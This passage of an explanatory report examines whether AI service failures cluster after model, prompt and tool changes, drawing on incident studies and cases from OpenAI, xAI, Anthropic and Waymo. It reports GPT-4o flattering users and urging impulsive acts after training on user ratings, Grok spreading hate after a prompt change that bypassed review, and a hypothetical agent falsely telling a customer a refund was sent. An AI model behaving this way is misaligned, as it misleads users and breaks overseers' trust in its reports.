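The team found that the measured failure rate of Windows Vista rose from the second beta to the near-final version, and again in the version that went on sale, although engineers had been fixing faults all along. The team suspected that people were using the versions differently, so it looked at the 1,000 most popular programs that didn't come with Windows. Among machines with the second beta, 63% ran no more than three of these programs, and only 6% ran ten or more. The unexpected increases disappeared when the team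 adjusted for the number of programs and the time the machine was running. Without that adjustment, an analyst would have concluded that each new version was worse than the last. Failure rates per machine or per user can therefore be misleading if people do more with the new version.

Bug counts are not a good substitute for failure rates either. *Interval quality* (2008) compared six releases of a large telecommunications system by the chance that a customer would see a failure within a certain time after release. That chance tended to be lower for releases with a higher density of defects. One possible reason is that customers find more defects in a release that more of them use, though that may not explain the whole pattern.

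### Four years of incidents at Microsoft's AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of AI services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's internal records, from June 2020 to February 2024. The services included Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. To analyze causes more closely, they selected severe incidents that had a detailed explanation and excluded false alarms.

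After GPT-4 was introduced in March 2023, incidents rose to nearly ten times their level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute this apparent cluster after a model release to the millions of users the GPT models attracted. Company policy prevented them from publishing the actual counts, and they don't divide incidents by use. If use rose by the same factor as incidents, the failure rate didn't change.

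Their search method could also have contributed. They counted an incident if it belonged to a generative AI service or its title contained a word such as "GPT", "OpenAI" or "LLM". As Microsoft built these models into more of its products, more incident titles would have contained those words, even if the products failed no more often than before.

Chen and colleagues give the following root causes and remedies for the severe incidents. The two halves of the table are separate lists, so entries in the same row are unrelated.

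| Root cause | Share | Remedy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Improvised fix | 22.4% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Rollback | 15.2% |
| External usage | 14.1% | Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Infrastructure fix | 12.1% |
| | | Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| | | Code fix | 7.6% |

The categories describe what was wrong, not when it went wrong, so adding up the causes that sound like changes would not show how many failures followed a change. A code bug could have arrived with that morning's release or have been there for a year. Operation errors include installing the wrong version of a dependency, which is a change, and letting a password expire, which is a failure to make one. External usage means that a customer used the service incorrectly, which could reflect an influx of new users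 or a mistake by one long-standing customer.

Configuration updates are the only category defined by a change. They account for 6.4% of incidents (part of the 24.5% for configuration), which is certainly too low an estimate for all changes. Rollbacks suggest a minimum of about 15%, because engineers need an earlier version to return to, although they may sometimes roll back as a precaution. If every configuration problem, code bug and operation error came from a recent change, the total would be 58.7%. The true share could be almost anywhere between these two figures, or higher if changes caused some of the infrastructure problems. Each incident gets only one label, so a release that failed because of a traffic surge has to be counted under either the release or the surge.

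Chen and colleagues also classify 35.7% of the severe incidents as deployment failures, but this category describes the symptom rather than the cause. It includes cases where customers couldn't deploy a model they had customised or couldn't get the computing resources they needed. Many of these failures may have had nothing to do with a new version.

In the broader analysis, people detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Chen and colleagues link this to monitors adapted from other kinds of service, and to 45.9% of the AI services still being in development or preview. People usually notice faults later than monitors do, so a test of timing based on detection dates would probably underestimate any clustering of incidents after changes.

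### Severe incidents in three months of 2025

A more recent study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), has less data but describes its categories in more detail. It covers all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers.

The inference engine, the software that loads a model and processes requests, accounted for 60% of the 156 incidents. Most of those were timeouts or shortages of computing resources. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16%, and operational failures for 4%. About a third of the six operational failures happened during rollouts, so a reader looking for the effect of changes might find only two incidents, or 1.3% of the total.

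That would be a serious underestimate. The model configuration category includes about 20 incidents with missing or incorrect headers, the information sent with a request. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend checking headers automatically to reduce errors during rollouts, so at least some of these incidents presumably happened during rollouts. The infrastructure category includes about eight incidents with faulty deployment templates. If all the header and template incidents followed changes, the total would be around 30 incidents, or 19%. Some of the engine failures might also have followed changes, since a new model that needs more memory could exhaust the available resources. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the one that appeared first in its summary, so its category could depend on the order in which an engineer described the problem.

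Growing use plausibly explains many of the timeouts. The models generated about 27% more text in June than in April, and responses slowed over the same period. Engineers took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of the incidents, which is consistent with temporary overload.

This study came close to testing timing directly. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded incidents for every day of the three months and used the deployment schedule as a source. They published the monthly pattern, in which the main group of severe incidents peaked in May, but not the deployment dates. Calculating a rate ratio would have required little more than those dates and the daily traffic.

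### Days with unusually many complaints

User complaints provide another measure. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed 3.7 million reports from US users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises the results. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Across Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, disruption days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

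Claude had 39 of the 51 disruption days, so it was disrupted on 43% of the days in that quarter. The other three services had 12 between them. Most of the increase therefore came from Claude, which was growing very quickly. It had almost no reports in early 2025 and nearly 315,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

A threshold based on the median number of reports can count growth in users as disruption. Suppose a service has a median of 100 reports a day over the whole period, but by the end it has grown so much that 1,100 users complain on a normal day. Each of those days would count as a disruption, even if the share of users who complain had never changed. ICT Business doesn't state which dates Ookla's median covers. If they include the quiet months of early 2025, some of Claude's disruption days may have been normal days for a larger service.

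The same rule is harder to trigger for a mature service. ChatGPT's median in April 2025 was 2,157 reports a day, so the threshold of ten times the median was over 21,000. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026. By April of that year, its median had fallen to 1,166, even though OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users.

ICT Business reports that Claude's disruption clustered around surges in demand, model releases and periods of platform instability. Of these sources, this report comes closest to claiming that AI failures concentrate after changes. But it doesn't give the number of disruption days inside and outside release periods, or separate releases from the surges in demand they may have caused. Anyone with the daily figures and Anthropic's release dates could test whether disruption clusters more around the real dates than around randomly shuffled ones.

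People also tend to attribute clusters of incidents to changes. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine prominent incidents between 12 and 17 November 2026, affecting organisations from Microsoft and Anthropic to the US National Security Agency. Wall Street executives and the agency reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to fixing security flaws, but explicit reporting of such a link existed only for the agency's own outage. The other incidents may have had the same cause, or their timing may have been a coincidence.

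### From outages to harmful answers

Almost all of this evidence concerns services that stopped, slowed down or returned errors. Many of these records would not include dangerous medical advice from a system that was otherwise working normally.

Chen and colleagues' study has the most overlap between service incidents and safety failures. In 14.5% of its severe incidents, the service was running but its output was invalid. Poor or meaningless answers accounted for 10.7% of incidents. The other 3.8% involved faulty content filters, which either let harmful content through or blocked acceptable requests. Content filters are a safety control, so ordinary engineering faults can lead to harmful behaviour. But such faults don't always come from changes. In one example, worn-out processors caused gibberish output.

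Hobbs argues that upgrades tend to cause obvious failures rather than subtle ones. For example, a telephone company overcharges a customer by several million dollars, not by a few cents. If AI worked the same way, operators would notice most bad releases quickly. But Hobbs concedes that people may miss the small errors, and the article's data can't show whether they do. The data come from a study of 97 bugs in an open-source program, 40 of which arose from the upgrade itself. All 97 affected whether the program ran, so the sample contained no wrong results for comparison.

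Changes may be more strongly linked to failures in behaviour than to outages, because replacing a model changes its answers directly, while the computers and networks around it may stay the same. A policy update can also make a previously acceptable answer count as a failure, which has no real equivalent among outages. But some harmful behaviour depends on what users ask. A model may have a weakness for months before someone discovers how to exploit it, and the failures would then cluster around the discovery.

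Harmful behaviour can also last longer than an outage. Customers notice an outage immediately, and engineers usually have a strong incentive to end it the same day. If a new model gives slightly worse advice about medicines, the resulting failures may be spread over months.

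## Failures after model swaps and policy updates

Operators usually replace a model because the new one did better in tests. If it also does better on real requests, failures should become rarer on the day of the switch. But they may become more common, because the new model gets some things wrong that the old one got right and that people had come to rely on.

### Negative flips

An input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. An input that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, while 4% of all inputs flip from right to wrong. Out of 100 inputs:

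| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The two-point gain is six positive flips minus four negative ones, and half of the new version's errors are on inputs the old version got right. The accuracy figures alone can't show this, because a rise from 90% to 92% could include anywhere from zero to eight negative flips per 100 inputs.

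Researchers also calculate the rate in different ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides negative flips by the number of inputs the old model got right rather than by all inputs. That gives 4/90, or 4.4%, instead of 4%. The gap is small here, but if the old model had been right only half the time, the paper's method would give twice the rate.

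That study made its models' answers reproducible, so every flip came from the update. Deployed assistants often give different answers to the same question. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, two runs of that model will show flips from right to wrong on about 4.75% of questions (0.95 × 0.05). An operator should therefore run the old version twice and count the flips before attributing flips in the new version to the update.

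### Why people do worse with a better model

Suppose a clerk uses the old version on the 100 inputs above. The clerk has learned which ten it gets wrong, corrects those by hand and accepts the other 90 without checking, so no errors get through. After the update, the clerk still checks the same ten. The model now gets six of those right, but it makes four new errors among the 90 the clerk doesn't check. The model's errors have fallen from ten to eight, but the errors that reach customers have risen from none to four.

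Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the system perform worse as a team. People learn when to trust the system, and the update makes what they learned out of date. They define compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version got 90 answers right and the new version gets 86 of those right, compatibility is 95.6%.

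People who never check an assistant's answers can protect themselves by not asking it questions it gets wrong. If users have stopped sending nine-tenths of the inputs that the old version fails on, they send 91 of the original 100, and the old version fails on one of them. The new version fails on the four negative flips and on an average of 0.4 inputs that both versions get wrong. The failure rate rises from 1.1% to 4.8% on the day of the switch, although the new version fails less often on the full set of 100.

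Both effects should fade as people learn the new version's weak points, much as Jalote and Murphy described for users of ordinary software. They would produce a real but temporary cluster of failures after each model swap. If the operator changes models every few weeks, people may never catch up.

The instructions given to a model can also go out of date. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers describe adjusting Claude Code, the company's coding tool, before each release because each model behaves slightly differently. A customer who only switches models keeps a prompt written for the old one.

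### Training models to keep their old successes

Several groups have tried to reduce negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors. In 2024 work that *RAGFlip* (2026) summarises, Schumann and colleagues interpolate between sets of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), aiming to keep the updated model's gains.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies classifiers that must learn new categories. A classifier scores every category, and its margin is how far the correct category's score exceeds the others. When margins shrink, a slight shift in the scores can turn a previously confident right answer into a wrong one. The method preserves the margins of the old categories, but the model may then learn the new ones less well.

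A company can't use any of these methods if it rents its model or buys a new retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to draw on. *RAGFlip* covers the retriever case. It compares the old and new retrievers query by query, because a better average can hide losses on individual queries.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a model produces its answer can predict which answers will flip. It used multiple-choice and coding questions and found no signal that worked universally. For now, the dependable way to find negative flips is to run both versions on the same inputs and score the results.

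### Measuring drift without scoring the answers

Scoring is expensive when nobody has written down the right answers. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, propose a drift statistic that doesn't need them:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request from normal use, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the operator runs both versions on a fixed set of test requests and counts how many outcomes differ.

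Suppose a bank's assistant passes three in every 100 requests to staff, and an update makes it authorise refunds for those three instead. D is 3%. If the next update reverses the change, D is again 3%, although the first update was risky and the second made the assistant safer. Abbas and colleagues accept this because they intend D only to identify requests that need inspection.

They also acknowledge that D ignores the content of answers, which is a more serious limit. If both versions answer all 100 inputs in the earlier example, D is zero despite ten flips. They recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how D behaves in real updates.

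Small test sets can also miss changes in outcomes. If none of 1,000 test requests changes outcome, the true rate of change could still be about 0.3%. For an assistant with 20,000 conversations a day, that would be up to 60 changed decisions daily.

Correctness scores can also miss changes. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five rounds of evaluation, while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5.

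### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Waymo have all described failures that followed a change, in enough detail to date them. These accounts exist because somebody noticed bad behaviour and engineers looked for a change and found one. Harmless updates and unexplained runs of bad answers rarely get public reports. The cases are good evidence of how a change can cause failures and how long people can take to notice, but collecting more of them wouldn't show how often changes cause failures or what share of all failures they account for.

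OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

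Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update's changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge its A/B tests. A model that had learned to get high ratings from users would naturally get high ratings from similar users in the test.

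Bajaj uses "evaluation blindness" for failures that look normal on every measurement in use, and calls the blindness incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it. The GPT-4o failure fits that description, because OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of its release checks. The drift statistic wouldn't have helped much, since it would count flattering and frank responses alike as answers.

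OpenAI didn't publish the number of sycophantic replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, though not all of them would have used GPT-4o that weekend. The company had expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it, so an outsider building a change log from announcements could easily have missed it.

OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If only the April update was bad, the share is 20%, but with so few updates the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have caused problems that nobody traced to them.

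### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

A policy update is often a few lines added to the system prompt, the text that an operator puts before every conversation. The model stays the same, so the operator may not repeat the tests that a new model has to pass. But unless the operator releases the update gradually, the new lines affect all conversations at once, whatever the topic.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions that set it off, which were about the name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling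 match. (xAI gave the time as PST, but California was on daylight time, so the change may have come an hour later by local clocks.)

The change had circumvented xAI's code review, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI reported no test results for it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. Outsiders therefore have no reliable figure for how many of Grok's replies went wrong, or what share. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

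The next failure came less than eight weeks later and had a different cause. xAI's statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, dates it to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to code that runs before the chatbot added a set of old instructions to the prompt. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to join in. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes.

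xAI's staff noticed the replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. No other xAI service was affected. The company normally tests a new model by itself and then again once it is connected to Grok, with the system prompt in place. It didn't say whether the code update had gone through any of these tests.

Another change makes the dates hard to interpret. On the evening of Sunday 6 July, about 31 hours before the code update, xAI added lines to Grok's public prompt, including one that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported this change at the time, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive on Tuesday, the day it switched Grok off. Both changes came shortly before the failures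 and ended on the same day. An outsider could see only the public prompt and would have blamed Sunday's lines, while xAI blames Monday's code update.

xAI bases this on ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. That is better evidence than timing, although the statement includes no results. It also takes more work than it might seem. The old text had 11 instructions, and removing them one at a time takes 11 tests. But if either of two lines can cause the fault by itself, removing only one of them makes no difference, and testing every pair takes another 55.

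The prompt was probably not the whole cause either. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the outburst was unsurprising because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. The new lines seem to have brought out behavior the model was already capable of. If so, deleting them ended the cluster of failures without removing the weakness.

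### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's failures were much less conspicuous. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a record on Anthropic's status page, gave dates for two bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse. The first affected a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from 26 August to 5 September.

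Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it find the bugs. It opened an incident about a month after the first bug began, and had fixed both bugs by the time it published the dates the following week. In its status notices, Anthropic called the two bugs unrelated but didn't identify the changes that introduced them or give any test results from before they appeared. It left the technical explanation to a separate postmortem.

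Its account of Claude Code in spring 2026 is more specific. Users complained for weeks that the tool had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

- **4 March.** Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits could make the tool appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
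- **26 March.** To save users money, Anthropic cleared Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- **16 April.** Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Together with other prompt changes, it made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

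The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. They later had two of Anthropic's models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

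Grok's May update skipped testing, but Anthropic tested its prompt line for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one by one and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A policy update can therefore pass testing when the evaluations are too narrow. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

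Anthropic released the prompt line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so the release date couldn't show which of the two was at fault. Comparing the new model's users with people still on Opus 4.6 would have shown no difference, because the line applied to both models and lowered both scores by 3%. Removing the line while keeping the model separated the line's effect from the model's.

Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, and their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. This is nearly the opposite of assistant B's three bad days, because the failures came from a few changes made on specific dates but looked from outside more like a persistent weakness.

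### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved. The older features had not caused this problem until the new prediction method triggered them.

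The new software was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had run the faulty software. Waymo filed it on 10 December, so dating the problem by the recall would place it more than three weeks after the fix. The filing doesn't describe how the August release performed in tests.

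Schools also go back in August, so the cars would have met far more school buses in September than in July. That alone could produce more violations after the release. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but few of those miles involved a stopped school bus, so violations would need to be measured per encounter rather than per mile. Waymo found the fault in the software, which is much stronger evidence than the dates.

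But the August release doesn't explain all the violations. In Austin, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's 20 had another cause or hadn't yet been traced to it. Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, according to Education Week (2026), and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports another six from Atlanta's public schools.

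One later case clearly involved another factor, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

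In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA gave no mileage or monthly counts, so the incident rate may still have fallen. About 13 weeks passed between the August release and the end of the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. Most incidents would therefore fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds. Police and schools were also watching for violations by then. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

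### How long the faults lasted

The four companies' accounts cover nine separate faults. The durations below run from the change, or from the start of the fault if the company didn't identify a change.

| Fault | Start | Removed | Duration | Use affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | about 5 days | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| Grok, May | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | a few hours | Grok on X |
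| Grok, July | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours | Grok on X |
| Claude, first bug | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Claude, second bug | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 days | some requests to three models |
| Waymo release | 20 August 2025 | 17 November | 89 days | 3,067 vehicles near school buses |
| Claude Code, reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | users who kept the default |
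| Claude Code, memory | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | sessions idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code, prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Claude Code with three models |

Four of the nine lasted five days or less, and a seven-day risk window would contain all the failures they caused. The window works badly for the longer ones. For example, none of Waymo's 12 citations falls within seven days of 20 August. A window opening on 15 September, when the software was widely deployed, would still close the day before the first known case.

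The impact of Claude's first bug increased 24 days after it began, so the week after the start would look better than the weeks that followed, and the rate ratio could misleadingly fall below 1. If a second change caused the increase on 29 August, it would appear in a complete change log, and another seven-day window would start that day. For Claude Code, at least one of the three faults was active on 41 days, 23 of them outside the seven-day windows.

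The faults that lasted the shortest time were mostly ones that strangers could see and quote. Grok's replies were public, and GPT-4o's flattery was easy to recognise. Faults that affected a small share of use, or made a tool slightly worse, tended to last longer. Nine faults are too few to establish a rule. The sample also leaves out faults so slight that nobody traced them, and those could have lasted longer than all nine.

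For faults that last a long time, comparing failure rates by version makes more sense than comparing them by days since the change. But the version has to include everything that can change. Claude Code's memory bug began and ended while the underlying models stayed the same, so a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown no change.

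## Tool changes, new users, and failures with no change behind them

An operator that logs all its own releases can still miss the change behind a failure, because the change may be in another company's tool or in who is using the assistant. Some failures have no change behind them.

### How a tool change reaches an agent

To use a tool, an agent needs a description of what the tool does and a schema listing the fields a call can contain and their formats. The model writes a call, a program sends it to the tool, and the agent acts on the reply.

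Suppose a shop's agent pays refunds through a payment company's tool. The payment company renames the field "amount" to "refund_amount", but the agent still uses the old schema, so the tool rejects its next call and returns an error message. The agent may correct the call, pass the case to a person, or assure the customer that the refund is on its way even though no money has moved.

If the tool instead starts reading amounts in pence, an agent that sends 40 for a £40 refund gets a success message, and the customer gets 40p. Error monitoring would show nothing unusual. The first failure happens within minutes of the change, but it may not reach the failure log until a customer checks a bank statement.

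Retries can multiply the damage. Suppose the tool slows down and needs 30 seconds to confirm a refund, while the agent waits only ten. The request times out, and the agent retries three times. Unless the tool recognises repeated requests, the customer gets four refunds.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a real tool call whose effect depends on the version that receives it. GitHub offers a server that lets agents create repositories (places to store code). When a request gives only a name, version 1.3 of the server makes the repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent that has read version 1.4's description can reasonably leave the privacy field blank, but if its call reaches version 1.3, the repository will be public.

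This can happen whenever the two versions run side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a router that chose among them at random, which should send about half of the calls written for version 1.4 to version 1.3. Every such call that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. In another test, they rolled all the copies back to version 1.3 while calls were waiting for approval, and every waiting call then requested a public repository too. They recorded the requests locally, so nothing leaked. Staged rollouts and rollbacks normally limit the damage from a bad change, but here they caused the failure. Setting the privacy field explicitly prevented it, as did keeping each session on one version.

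### Experiments that alter an agent's tools

Several experiments in 2026 changed or broke tools on purpose. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and tried to make one tool call go wrong in most of the 1,920 runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference.

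After a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of runs. Kraishan gives no equivalent figure for runs without a fault, so some of those calls may have been ordinary work. Sequences of identical calls were much rarer, at 1.1%.

Two other papers tested which kinds of change do the most harm. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) edited tools for a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models but broke down the effects of tool edits for only one, Hunyuan-3-High. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell. Kraishan counts a run as successful if it ends in the same state as a separate run without a fault, which happened 63.3% of the time even when nothing went wrong.

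| Change | Kraishan | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field renamed | 4.1 | 0.7 | not tested separately |
| Description altered | not tested | 1.3 | 21.1 |
| Tool added | not tested | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool removed | 23.4 | not tested | 5.3 |

The large differences have plausible explanations. Xu and colleagues made tool descriptions false, for example by saying that a tool could read only certain types of file, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues only added out-of-date examples or marketing language, and the model could still see the correct schema. Kraishan removed a tool that the standard solution used, while Xu and colleagues made sure that every task remained solvable.

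Xu and colleagues' breakdown also rests on very few tasks. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and the drops for adding and removing tools are one task each. Their headline losses average 22% on one benchmark and 26% on the other, but these come from altered user requests, procedures and conversation histories as well as altered tools.

The small effect of renaming a field may not carry over to real changes. Kraishan's fault rejected only one call, and then the old name worked again. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the model the new name from the start. Neither study tested an agent that keeps using an old schema for days. When the model already had the current schema, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that retrying raised accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.7%, while giving the model a specific list of what was wrong with its call raised it to 81.3%.

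*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer series of changes. It used 123 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, and had an AI model edit them over five rounds the way real developers do. Another model scored agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4's average score fell by 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 14.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 5%. The two weakest models, which had scored below 4 with the original tools, didn't get worse.

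In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool description, it searched by city and found them all. The edited description mentioned another tool for looking up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes and searched between just two stations. Every call worked, but the list was incomplete, and the score fell from 10 to 5.

Liu and colleagues also compared older versions of real servers with the current ones. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with the old versions and 7.56 with the current ones, so its score was 14% higher after the real updates. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the difference as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem. Because they generated the tasks from the current versions, the tasks may suit those versions better. This bias could also explain part of the drop in the main experiment.

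*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Amazon, found the largest losses. Of 70 combinations of model and task set, 69 did worse with faulty tools, by up to 46.7 points. The test was deliberately severe, with each call having a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five times per task. When that chance was 5%, one small model completed 53% of its retail tasks, compared with about 64% when the tools worked. Calls that timed out never took effect, so the experiment couldn't produce anything like the four refunds.

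### A lasting rise or a short burst?

These experiments show that tool changes can cause failures, but not that the failures would cluster just after the change. If a new set of tools is harder to use, it will stay harder until someone improves it. A seven-day rate ratio will therefore understate the effect, as it does for a faulty model that stays in use.

A short burst of failures is more likely when the agent is still using an old schema, or when old and new versions of a tool are both running. Both problems can end quickly, once the agent gets the new schema or the rollout finishes.

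An agent's memory can prolong failures that follow a tool change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that stored records of how to call a tool become invalid when its interface changes. If nobody removes them, a growing share of the agent's memory will be wrong. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested methods that let agents learn from earlier tasks while the available tools changed through six versions. The methods helped at first, but the gains didn't consistently last as the tools changed.

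Tool changes can also be hard to date. On 28 July 2026, a revision of MCP changed how agents begin communicating with tools. About four weeks later, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that only three of the 188 servers it could test were using the new version. A seven-day window starting on 28 July would have missed most of the switches. An operator needs to record when each of its own tools changed, which may be months after the announcement.

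### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

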